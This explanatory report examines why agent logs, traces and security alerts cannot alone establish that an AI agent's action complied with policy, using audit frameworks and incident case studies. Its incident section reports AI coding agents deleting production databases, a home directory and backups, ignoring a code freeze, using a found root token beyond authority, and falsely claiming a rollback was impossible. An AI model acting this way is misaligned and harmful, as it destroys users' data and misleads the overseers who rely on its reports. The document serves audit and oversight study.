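# Why logs and threat alerts cannot by themselves show that an AI system's decision followed policy

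## What is asked of an AI system's decision after the fact, and which tools are used to answer?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions chosen by a language model, such as sending an email or changing a database. Organisations that run agents keep records of what the agents do, and often also run software that monitors for signs of attack. Days or months after an action, an auditor, a customer or a regulator may ask whether it followed the policy in force at the time. Questions like this are called post-hoc audit questions.

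*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a fictional teaching case about a firm whose document agent summarises the papers in a client folder and emails documents to people. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address outside the firm. Its chat interface has logged a confirmation under an employee's account, and the firm's mail gateway has logged the delivery. The authorization server, which issues permissions called "grants", has no grant on file that covers this email. The next day, someone asks whether policy allowed the email.

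*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper lists three questions that then matter: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

Finding out what happened means reconstructing which file and address were involved, at what time, and after which earlier steps. Finding out who was responsible means tracing a longer chain of events, which may run from a user through the agent to a third-party add-on and an outside service, and may include a human approval. A log that records only the final step identifies the component that sent the message, but not who was behind it.

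Whether the email complied is a different kind of question, because answering it requires comparing an event with a rule. If the firm's policy requires only a click in the chat interface, the email of 6 March complies. If the policy instead requires a prior grant naming the recipient and the file, the same email violates it, provided the authorization server's log is complete. The event is the same in both cases, so no description of it, however detailed, can show whether the email complied unless the policy is also known.

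Knowing that an AI system's output was correct does little to show that its decision followed policy. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an internal assistant that accurately answers a question about executive pay using data the person asking had no right to see. A team that saved the prompt and the answer has what ISACA calls a "transcript", but cannot tell from it what the assistant retrieved, whether the person was entitled to see it, or whether any policy check ran.

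Auditors in other fields have long used this structure, which Zhao borrows from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements. The policy supplies the criteria, the actions in a given period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. The firm in the example tells people that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could not check this claim as it stands, even with every log, because it does not specify a policy version, a period or any records.

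### Agents, tool calls and policies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government cyber security agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, describes an agent as a language model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The harness is the software that runs these components and passes the model's requests to the tools. It usually also writes the agent's log, so the main record of an agent's conduct often comes from the system under audit.

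An agent acts by making tool calls, each of which names a tool and gives it arguments. In the example, the tool sends email, and the arguments include the recipient and the attachment. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studies a service, usually called a policy decision point, that checks each call before it runs and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. Many agents run without one, so whoever asks about compliance has to compare the calls with the policy afterwards.

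A policy here is a set of rules written by the organisation. Some rules are structural, meaning that a machine can check them from recorded fields. The firm's policy P-7, version 3, is structural. It requires every email that leaves the firm with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email is sent. Other rules are semantic and need judgement about meaning, such as a rule that the agent "discloses no identifying information". An email can satisfy a structural rule and still break a semantic one. A recipient's complaint about a disclosure concerns a semantic rule, so a valid grant under P-7 would not answer it.

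The version number matters because policies change, and the auditor needs the text that applied when the agent acted. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes an agent that could not reliably tell current provisions from superseded ones. Under SOC 2, a framework for reporting on service companies' controls, using a superseded provision counted as a control failure even when it made the agent verify customers more strictly than necessary. The fix was to check the version whenever the agent retrieved a policy document, and to record the document's identifier, a fingerprint of that version and the time.

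A reviewer had to approve each new policy document before the agent could use it, so whenever the rules changed, the agent kept working from the old text until the new one was approved. Until then, "the policy in force" could mean either the text the compliance team had issued or the text the agent was using, and an auditor would have to decide which was meant before comparing anything with it.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

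Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of the system. A system is auditable if it creates and keeps reliable evidence and lets an auditor see enough of it to do both. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

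Effort put into auditing cannot make up for missing auditability. An auditor who arrives at the firm on 7 March, however skilled, cannot add a field that nobody recorded on 6 March. In response to the objection that better-aligned models will make audits less important, Nian and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable inside a poorly instrumented system. Its operator might be right that it never broke a rule and still be unable to show it. The paper's vocabulary is useful, but its procedure is less proven because the paper tests the parts separately and does not audit a deployed system from start to finish.

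An audit finds a compliance claim *supported* when the records establish it, *contradicted* when they refute it, and *undecidable* when they do neither. Zhao considers emails from the firm's agent under five states of the evidence, and the verdict changes with which evidence survives and who wrote it.

### Two families of tools

Organisations mostly use two kinds of tool to answer these questions. Evidence-collection tools record or gather what happened, and can preserve the facts needed to judge an action. Threat-detection tools flag events that look dangerous, and can help people decide what to examine. Neither kind of output shows by itself that an action followed policy. Showing that requires a stated rule, records that contain the facts the rule refers to, and some reason to believe those records are accurate and leave out nothing relevant.

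| Tool | What it takes in | What it puts out | Question behind its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence collection** | | | |
| Application log | Events that a developer chose to log | Time-stamped entries | What did the program do, and where did it fail? |
| Execution trace | The model calls and tool calls of one run | A tree of timed steps | Which step was slow or caused the wrong answer? |
| Observability platform | Metrics, logs and traces from many runs | Dashboards, searches, evaluation scores | Is the system working well, and at what cost? |
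| Compliance evidence collector | Approvals, privileged tool calls, policy exceptions | Records tied to a policy version | What can we show an assessor about this control? |
| Sealed log | Log entries | The same entries with fingerprints or signatures | Has anyone changed these entries since? |
| **Threat detection** | | | |
| Security event monitor | Logs from across a network, detection rules, threat intelligence | Alerts and reports | Might an attack be under way? |
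| Guardrail classifier | The text of a prompt, an answer or a tool call | A label, or a decision to pass or block | Does this content look harmful? |
| Anomaly detector | Current activity and a baseline of normal activity | A flag or a score | Is this unusual? |
| Pre-deployment scanner | Code and configuration | A list of weaknesses | Could someone exploit this system? |

The simplest tool is the application log. *AgentTrace* (2026), which proposes a logging framework for agents, treats a log as a function that turns each runtime event and its context into a record with fixed fields. The designer chooses the fields, and there can be few of them. For example, *Brain API* (2026) describes the log of an ordinary admission check as holding one proposal and one verdict.

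A trace divides a run into spans, which are timed steps such as model calls or tool calls, and nests them to show which step led to which. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run produces tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 for one database assistant. Engineers use traces to find faults. The agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) record their own calls so that their developers can connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call that caused it. Each of those agents keeps its own log, so developers must join the logs before they can follow a request across several agents.

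How much a span records depends on its settings, and the usual defaults suit debugging and privacy better than audit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open-source project's shared format for traces, recommends recording a tool's name but makes the arguments and result of a tool call opt-in, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Under those defaults, a trace of the 6 March email would show that the agent used its email tool, when it did, and whether the call ended in an error. It would not show the recipient or the attachment, the two details P-7 covers. The conventions are marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to their own repository, so the defaults may change.

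Observability platforms gather such traces from many runs, along with logs and metrics. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) lists what they add for agents: dataset management, experiment tracking, evaluations, prompt optimisation and deployment management. These functions are for people improving a product. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), notes that the inherited models of traces and spans do not fully capture information specific to language-model agents, such as retrieved passages, the stated rationale for a tool call, and messages between agents.

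Compliance evidence collectors come closest to showing an auditor whether a decision followed policy. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a design in which the collector must record human approvals, rejected approvals, privileged tool calls and policy exceptions, among other events. Its example approval record links the approver, the agent, the policy and its version number, the time, and three signatures. A separate audit agent, not the collector, evaluates the records against the policies, and its verdict can be no better than the fields it receives.

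A sealed log protects entries that already exist. Nian and colleagues grade this protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash chain stores in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the links after it. At the highest level, signatures let an outside party verify the entries without relying on the original system. All four levels concern integrity, which means that recorded entries have not changed since they were written, rather than completeness, which means that every relevant event was recorded.

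The best-documented tool for detecting threats is the security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) defines it as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data "for the purpose of cyber security". A SIEM compares activity with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules and filters, and raises alerts for a security team to investigate. Under the guidance, an alert is correct when a security event or incident is occurring, so tuning a SIEM for accuracy means tuning it to detect attacks. The guidance also advises against using a SIEM mainly to centralise logs, and recommends other tools for organisations whose primary aim is compliance or auditing.

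Guardrail classifiers and anomaly detectors work closer to the agent. Aegis, a tool from Nian and colleagues, extracts the text from a tool call's arguments and scans it for signs of risk before the call runs. It also evaluates configurable policies, which a pure classifier does not do. The detectors in *When Agentic Executions Fail* use the timing, status and content of the finished trace to look for faults. That trace includes each guardrail decision as its own span, so an evidence-collection tool holds the output of a threat-detection tool. Threat detection also depends on evidence collection, since a SIEM needs logs to work.

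Scanners check an agent's code before the agent has sent anything. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with their tool Agent Audit and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted unvalidated input from the language model. These findings are good reasons to fix the code, but they are not evidence about any particular email. Nian and colleagues also caution that such findings do not prove a violation will occur at runtime.

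The division into two families has some official support. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories. Two of these are security monitoring, which checks whether the system is "secure against attacks and misuse", and compliance monitoring, which checks whether it follows regulations and directives. Each has its own difficulties. The report also calls the field's terminology nascent, and real products can fit more than one row of the table, so it is safer to classify each output by the question it helps answer than to assign the whole product to one family.

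Sometimes neither family of tools detects a problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action in them appears under the trusted agent's identity.

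## What must a record contain before compliance can be decided?

The procurement agent's logs were misleading because they attributed an attacker's actions to a trusted identity. Even an accurate log can leave an auditor unable to judge an action if it omits a fact the rule depends on. Starting from the verdict the auditor has to deliver helps identify which facts are needed.

Nian and colleagues write a defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy π, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record from alteration. Each part depends on a condition that the agent system has to meet.

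| Part of the verdict | Condition on the system | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability: the record holds enough fields to reconstruct the action | The log shows a database call but not the query or the data that came back |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the retries, approvals and handoffs around the action | The log shows an email but not the earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
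| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability: the record holds every fact needed to apply the rule | The rule requires approval, and the log has no field for it |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution: the record links the action back to whoever started it | The log shows agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A delegated the task |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity: nobody can change the record unnoticed | Anyone with access to the database can edit old entries |

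For the first condition, the paper measures coverage (whether an action appears in the record) separately from fidelity (how many of the action's necessary fields survive). A log that lists every tool call, but only by name, has full coverage and close to zero fidelity. A trace under OpenTelemetry's default settings is similar.

Context can change what an action means. Suppose a policy check blocked an agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary send or a retry that got around the check. Nian and colleagues measure context by the share of a run's phases that appear in the record, but they acknowledge that this measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian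 and colleagues leave the problem open.

Without integrity, an auditor cannot trust the other four conditions, and without the action and its context, there is nothing to compare with the policy. Compliance does not depend on responsibility, since the email of 6 March can violate P-7 even if nobody ever establishes who asked the agent to send it. The argument for exactly five conditions is informal, as the paper states, and rests on the decision to write the verdict in five parts. An auditor who only has to report whether an action complied could do without r.

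### When a field is missing

A structural policy checked against a log L has three possible results in this framework: comply, violate, or ⊥, which stands for undecidable. Proposition 1 of the paper gives a condition for the third. Write F(π) for the set of fields that policy π requires, S(π) for the steps whose records could help decide it, and R(s) for the fields that the log preserves about step s. S(π) includes steps other than the action itself, such as an earlier approval. The proposition is then:

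If a policy applies to at least one step, and the same field needed to check the policy is missing from the record of every step it applies to, then compliance with that policy cannot be decided from the log.

If a required field is missing from every relevant step, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof is short because a policy is defined as decidable only when the recorded fields together include all the required ones. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep. In practice, it means that whoever designs the log's format decides, before the first event, which rules can be checked later.

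Later analysis can recover a missing field only if the record contains other evidence of it. An auditor can sometimes infer who wrote a passage from its style, but has no basis for inferring an approval from a log that never mentions approvals.

Many rules apply only under certain conditions or offer more than one way to comply. The proposition does not fit such rules, because it represents a policy as a list of fields that the auditor needs every time. Judging these rules requires a method based on the facts of each case.

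### Logs in which facts can be unknown

A method for checking logs against policy existed well before AI agents, in work on hospital privacy. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats a log as a structure that marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown. An example of a basic fact, which logicians call an atom, is "A sent message M to B at time 7".

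The paper describes four reasons a fact can be unknown. It may need human judgement. It may concern the future, such as whether a hospital will meet a deadline that has not yet passed. It may be held at another site, as when one system stores messages and another stores staff roles. Or the log may omit some past moments, so an auditor cannot be sure what happened in between. As more records arrive, an unknown fact can become true or false, but the paper assumes that a fact that is already true or false never changes. This is a strong assumption for an audit because it does not allow for an entry that later turns out to be forged.

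The algorithm, called reduce, takes a log L and a policy φ written as a logical formula. It works through the formula piece by piece:

- It replaces each atom that the log makes true with "true" and each atom that the log makes false with "false", and leaves unknown atoms as they are.
- Where the formula joins conditions with "and" or "or", it handles each condition separately and joins the results in the same way.
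- Where the formula covers every item of some kind, such as every message the hospital sent, it finds the matching items in the log, checks each one, and adds a condition covering any further items that later records reveal.

The last step cannot try every possible message, because there are infinitely many and the algorithm would never stop. Garg and colleagues therefore require each such rule to include a restriction that only finitely many items in the log can satisfy. A quick check of the formula before the audit begins confirms that the rule meets this requirement.

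The output, reduce(L, φ) = ψ, is a residual policy containing what remains to be settled. When the log grows, the auditor runs the algorithm again on ψ instead of starting over. Garg and colleagues prove three properties:

- **Termination.** Every run finishes, provided the policy has passed the preliminary check.
- **Correctness.** For every log L′ that extends L, the original policy φ is true in L′ exactly when ψ is, and false in L′ exactly when ψ is.
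- **Minimality.** The only atoms left to settle in ψ are atoms of φ whose value in L is unknown.

Correctness means that an auditor can check only the residual, without the original policy, and reach the same conclusion about compliance. If the residual is also minimal, the auditor never has to recheck a fact that the log already establishes.

In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's records department must answer a patient's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and the first run leaves an obligation to respond by day 33. On day 11 Bob, who works in the records department, sends her a message. The second run confirms Bob's role, the recipient and the deadline. The response satisfies the rule if the message contains Alice's medical record and if responding was infeasible on both day 3 and day 7, the two earlier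 times in the log since her request. A person must judge these three facts.

### Ten thousand refunds

The same method applies to an AI agent. Suppose a shop's policy requires a manager to approve refunds above $100 before they are paid, and its agent pays 10,000 refunds in a month, 600 of them above $100. The log records each refund's number, customer, amount and time, but has no field for an approver.

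Let approved(i) mean that a manager approved refund i before the agent paid it. The policy is then:

φ = for every refund i, amount(i) ≤ 100 or approved(i)

For a refund of $40, the log makes the first condition true. "True or approved(i)" is true whatever the value of approved(i), so the refund complied and nobody needs to know whether a manager saw it. The same goes for all 9,400 refunds of $100 or less. For a refund of $250 the first condition is false, and "false or approved(i)" comes down to approved(i), which is unknown. The residual policy is therefore a list of 600 facts, one for each large refund:

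ψ = approved(i₁) and approved(i₂) and … and approved(i₆₀₀)

The algorithm would also keep a condition covering any refund missing from the log. In audit terms, the records support compliance for 9,400 refunds and leave it undecidable for 600.

Proposition 1 gives a different answer. The policy requires two fields, the amount and the approval, and no log entry contains the approval, so under the proposition compliance is undecidable. That is correct for the month as a whole, because compliance is still undecided for 600 refunds. But the proposition gives the same answer for the $40 refund alone, which is wrong. It would also be wrong for a month in which no refund exceeded $100, because the log would show that every recorded refund complied.

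The proof's definition of decidability is wrong because under it the auditor always needs every required field. The proposition holds for a rule such as "every refund needs prior approval", where the auditor needs the missing field in every case, so all 10,000 refunds would be undecidable. The proposition can also fail when an action is a violation. If the shop's policy also banned refunds above $500, a $700 refund would break it whether or not anyone had approved it. A better test for a single action is to fill in the missing facts in every possible way. The action is undecidable if some ways make it comply and others make it a violation; otherwise, the missing facts are irrelevant.

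To report the quality of its logs, an organisation could use one measure that Nian and colleagues propose, the share of policies that a record can decide. For the shop's single rule that share is zero, even though the log shows whether 94% of the refunds complied. The residual policy is more useful to an auditor because it identifies the other 600 refunds and the one fact that each of them lacks.

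It also helps the auditor decide where to look next. Suppose the managers give approvals in a separate ticketing system, and the auditor finds tickets for 540 of the large refunds, each dated before the payment. Another run of reduce removes those 540 and leaves 60. The auditor can call those 60 violations only if the ticketing system records every approval. Garg and colleagues make the same point about patient consent. If the log might be missing past events, an auditor who finds no consent in it cannot conclude that the patient never gave any. If the managers approved refunds by word of mouth, there may be no second record, and all 600 may stay permanently undecidable.

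The rule requires a manager to approve a refund before it is paid, so future entries need to record the approver's name, the time of the approval, the refund it covered, and the approver's job on that day. A staff directory that lists only current jobs would give the wrong answer about anyone who has since moved. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, attaches a time to every statement about a role for this reason. In its example, Alice can be a physician on 15 September 2011 and not on the next day.

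### The policy is part of the record

Both methods take the policy as given. Nian and colleagues define their verdict under "a stated policy π", and `reduce` takes φ as an input. In a real audit, someone has to establish what π or φ was when the decision was made, which also requires a record.

Suppose the shop lowered its approval threshold from $100 to $50 during the month and kept neither the old text nor the date of the change. If 700 of the refunds were above $50 but no higher than $100, they needed approval only under the new threshold. The auditor can clear only the 8,700 refunds of $50 or less, which comply under both versions. The number of undecidable refunds rises from 600 to 1,300, although the refund log has not changed. The record therefore has to include the policy's text, its version and the period when it was in force. The finance agent described earlier kept much of this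 each time it retrieved a policy document.

The auditor needs the whole policy, including its exceptions. Datta and colleagues found that the clauses of US privacy law fall into two groups. Some permit a disclosure if a condition holds, and others forbid it unless a condition holds. A disclosure complies when it satisfies at least one applicable permitting clause and every applicable forbidding clause. One clause of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. Another requires the patient's authorisation before any use or disclosure of psychotherapy notes, with exceptions that include use for treatment by the person who wrote them. An auditor who had only the first clause would approve a disclosure of those notes for treatment even when the second forbids it.

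Someone also has to translate the policy into a formula that a machine can process. Even for the refund rule, they must decide whether two $60 refunds on one order count as a single $120 refund, and whether a deputy standing in for a manager counts as a manager. The proofs about reduce concern the formula and apply to the written policy only as far as the translation is faithful, so an auditor should keep the policy and the formula together and be able to see who made these choices.

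### Policies that need judgement

The refund rule is structural, but compliance with a semantic policy can remain undecided even when no field is missing. For example, a policy might require that an agent "discloses no identifying information", and the log might hold the complete text of an email that mentions "the village's only heart surgeon". The auditor would still have to judge whether those words identify someone to the recipient, and no additional field in the log would supply that judgement.

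Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies. They leave open which semantic policies a machine could decide from a record, and how much more complex the record would have to be. Garg and colleagues include semantic conditions in their logic but mark them as "subjective", meaning that their value is unknown until a person provides it. They prove that if the log contains every other fact, the residual policy simplifies to true, false, or a combination of subjective atoms joined by "and" and "or". An auditor with a perfect log may therefore still need a person to judge the subjective conditions.

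Even when a policy contains a subjective term, the log alone can settle some cases. One of the paper's example policies allows a hospital to send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Whether a purpose counts as treatment is subjective. But if the log contains the patient's consent, the disclosure is allowed whatever its purpose. If the recipient is not the patient's doctor and the log reliably shows that the patient never consented, the disclosure is a violation whatever its purpose. Someone has to judge the purpose only when the information went to the patient's own doctor without consent. An organisation can reduce the need for such judgements by writing policies that offer an alternative the log can verify, such as signed consent.

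HIPAA's Privacy Rule gives some idea of how much judgement a real law requires. It has 84 clauses about transmitting information, and in the formal version that Garg and colleagues use, these contain 881 atoms, of which 578 are subjective. That leaves a machine with 303, or about a third. The paper estimates that "a slight amount of design effort", such as standard message formats, would make 402 of the subjective atoms checkable by machine and leave 176 for people. All of its clause-by-clause estimates assume that somebody has done this work:

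| Share of a clause's atoms that a machine can check | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures are counts of atoms in the text of the law, so they do not show what share of actual disclosures a machine could decide. That share depends on how often each clause applies, and the paper had no real data on this. A hospital whose disclosures fell mostly under the 17 clauses would need few human judgements, while one that relied on the last six would need a judgement each time.

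Garg and colleagues give an example policy in which the sender labels each message with the patient concerned, the kind of information inside and the purpose, and a machine reads the labels. This turns a subjective condition into an objective one, but they note that the labels may not match the content. Somebody would still have to find out whether the labels are true, because the machine only checks whether each message has the right one. The problem is worse with an AI agent, since the system under audit may be the one writing the labels.

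Speed does not seem to be an obstacle. A later paper, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), implements the reduce algorithm with two shortcuts for indexing the database, uses it to check simulated logs against the HIPAA Privacy Rule, and finds it fast enough for practical use. Datta and colleagues add that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the log. Because the logs were simulated, the experiment is better evidence about speed than about how many questions a working hospital's records would leave open.

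People have to answer those open questions, some of which are about another person's state of mind. One HIPAA clause lets a hospital alert the police to a patient's death if the hospital suspects that a crime caused it. Datta and colleagues point out that without the suspicion requirement, the clause would let hospitals give the police health information about anyone who had died. A hospital could have staff tick a box when they suspect a crime, and a machine could verify that the box was ticked. The tick would show that somebody claimed to suspect a crime, but an auditor would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

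## Which questions did the records of real incidents leave open?

In the refund example, the auditor could name the missing field and the 600 refunds it affected. The public evidence after a real incident is less precise. It often consists of a user's account, a short company statement and press reports that draw on both. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, users reported that AI coding agents had destroyed their data. For each incident, an auditor could ask which rule or authority permitted the agent to do it.

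### Replit's agent and the production database, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data. SaaStr reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when changes are forbidden, and SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

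Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production at the time, so an agent working on a draft could access the live data. Replit soon began separating the databases. Its current documentation describes an agent that reads production data through a read-only copy.

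Whether the deletion broke a rule depends on how Lemkin worded the freeze, and accounts of the wording differ. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, mentions repeated instructions "not to make changes" in its entry *Incident 1152*. An article from The Register, listed in the same entry, describes instructions not to change any code without permission. Deleting data plainly violates a ban on all changes, so if that wording is right, the records contradict any claim that the agent followed its instructions. A ban on code changes might not cover the deletion. An auditor would need the text of the warnings to know which wording Lemkin used.

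The shared database explains how the agent was able to delete production data, but not who, if anyone, had authorised it to do so. SaaStr found that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction.

When questioned afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Its statements about the deletion need confirmation from another source, because it was wrong about something so easy to check. It had told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July saying that the rollback had worked, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents.

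Masad promised a post-mortem to establish "exactly what happened", NDTV reported. The fixes he announced would make a repeat less likely, but they do not document what the agent was permitted to do that day. The number of press reports does not add much either, because the AI Incident Database lists five articles and the extracts it shows from three of them attribute the story to Lemkin. Summaries can also introduce errors. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back.

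### A shell command in Cursor, August 2025

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a post on Cursor's public forum, the user fegome90-cmd reported that on 13 August 2025 the agent ran a command to delete the user's entire home directory. The user had asked for help with a web demo. macOS blocked some of the deletions, but the user lost personal documents and had no backup.

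Everything known about this incident comes from that one report. The user was not certain where the command came from, writing that it "appears to have been injected or suggested by the AI". Cursor replied with sympathy but neither confirmed nor disputed the account. It recommended using auto-run, the setting that lets the agent run commands without asking, only in an isolated environment, and said users can also turn it off or restrict the agent to a list of permitted commands. The thread contains no logs or investigation findings.

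Judging by the reply, a record of the user's auto-run settings would have helped. If auto-run was on with no list of permitted commands, the settings allowed the agent to run anything. If it was off, Cursor should have asked first, and running the command "without warning or confirmation" would point to a fault in the harness. The user did not mention the setting, so we can't tell whether the command was permitted. In a similar thread, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, another user insists that they never asked the agent to touch their user directory. Checking that would require the exact text of the request.

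### DataTalks.Club and Terraform, February 2026

The third incident has the fullest account because Alexey Grigorev, who gave the agent its instructions, published a timeline of his own mistakes. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the systems behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing the resources it manages.

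Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the platform's existing setup. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform acted as if the existing infrastructure did not exist and began building duplicates. He stopped Terraform and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

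While the agent worked, Grigorev copied an archive from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with an older one from the archive, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups.

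Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, restored the database 24 hours later from a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account. Its support staff confirmed that AWS had received a request to delete everything. AWS's record of that request is much better evidence than the agent's own account because the agent did not control it, but the public knows of the record only through Grigorev. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* adds little corroboration, since it lists only two reports, one of them Grigorev's post, and shows no company response.

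Whether Grigorev authorised the command is harder to establish than the deletion itself. He had authorised the agent to remove duplicates. He then read its plan to use `terraform destroy` and did not object, but he had no written rule on whether silence counted as approval. He also did not know that the state file had changed, so he misunderstood what the command would delete. A log entry that read "user allowed terraform destroy" would have been accurate but misleading. To establish what he had approved, the record would need the list of resources the command was about to delete and some sign that he had seen it.

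Grigorev has since barred agents from running Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself. Under these rules, an auditor could call the same command a violation without having to interpret his silence.

A case from April 2026 raises the same problem with a credential instead of an approval. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying* (2026) reports that the agent had found an access token with unrestricted "root" privileges. A log showing that the system accepted the token would establish that the agent was technically able to delete the data, but not that PocketOS had allowed it to use the token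 for that purpose.

### The container fallacy

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) examines the Replit, Cursor and DataTalks.Club incidents and finds the same question open in all three, namely under what governance regime the destructive action was authorised. The paper uses the term "container fallacy" for inferring that the question can be answered because a log exists. A container is any form of evidence, such as a trace, a signed permission or a sealed log.

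The fallacy is persuasive because a container often does contain the answer to a related question. For example, a firewall for tool calls may log that it allowed a call that turned out to be destructive. The log covers only the decision to let the call through, but a reader may assume that it covers the destruction too. Someone has to look at the target system to learn what changed there. Solozobov surveys seven classes of container and finds that each leaves at least one kind of question unanswered. AWS's record of the deletion request, likewise, shows what the agent asked AWS to do but not what Grigorev had authorised.

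Solozobov's alternative is to treat sufficiency as a relation between three things:

S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E

Q is the set of questions an outside party is entitled to ask, P is the set of properties a decision can have, and E is the set of evidence sources. 2^E is the set of all combinations of those sources. A question, a property and a combination of sources belong to S when the combination is enough to establish the property for that question. In the Replit case, the text of Lemkin's warnings might be enough to establish the rule for the question "did the agent obey its user?", but it would not help answer "who gave the agent write access to production?".

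The previous section's result about missing fields applied to one policy and one log. This relation also covers an auditor who combines several sources to reach an answer, as Grigorev did with his own memory, the agent's messages and AWS's findings.

### Eight properties and a score

The Decision Evidence Maturity Model (DEMM) divides a decision into eight properties. Applied to Grigorev's account, they give this result:

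| Property | What an auditor asks | What the account of DataTalks.Club provides |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who performed the action? | Claude Code, in Grigorev's session |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and with what approval? | Grigorev's request to delete duplicates, then his silence |
| Action boundary | What did someone request, allow or block, and what ran? | A request to delete duplicates; a command that deleted everything in the state file |
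| Policy basis | Which rule applied? | No rule on destructive commands until afterwards |
| Decision basis | What evidence or reasoning supported the action? | The agent's stated reason, that Terraform would be cleaner |
| Data and resource touch | What did the action reach or change? | The database, network, load balancers and backups |
| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use? | The product's name, but no model version |
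| Verification strength | Can anyone check the evidence, or is it only narrated? | Narrated by Grigorev, including what AWS told him |

Each property receives one of five verdicts:

- Fully fillable means that the evidence establishes the property.
- Partially fillable means that it establishes some of it, and the verdict describes the gap.
- Structurally unfillable means that the available records cannot supply it.
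- Opaque applies to the model's internal reasoning, which DEMM does not try to reconstruct.
- Conflicting means that two sources disagree.

These verdicts are about evidence, not compliance. Even when every property that a question needs is fully fillable, the records may contradict the claim.

Solozobov's software also combines the verdicts into a completeness score. It merges actor identity and principal authority into a single property, which leaves seven. Fully fillable and opaque properties score 1, partially fillable ones score 0.5 by default, and unfillable ones score 0. All three incidents come out with two fully fillable properties, two partially fillable, two unfillable and one opaque:

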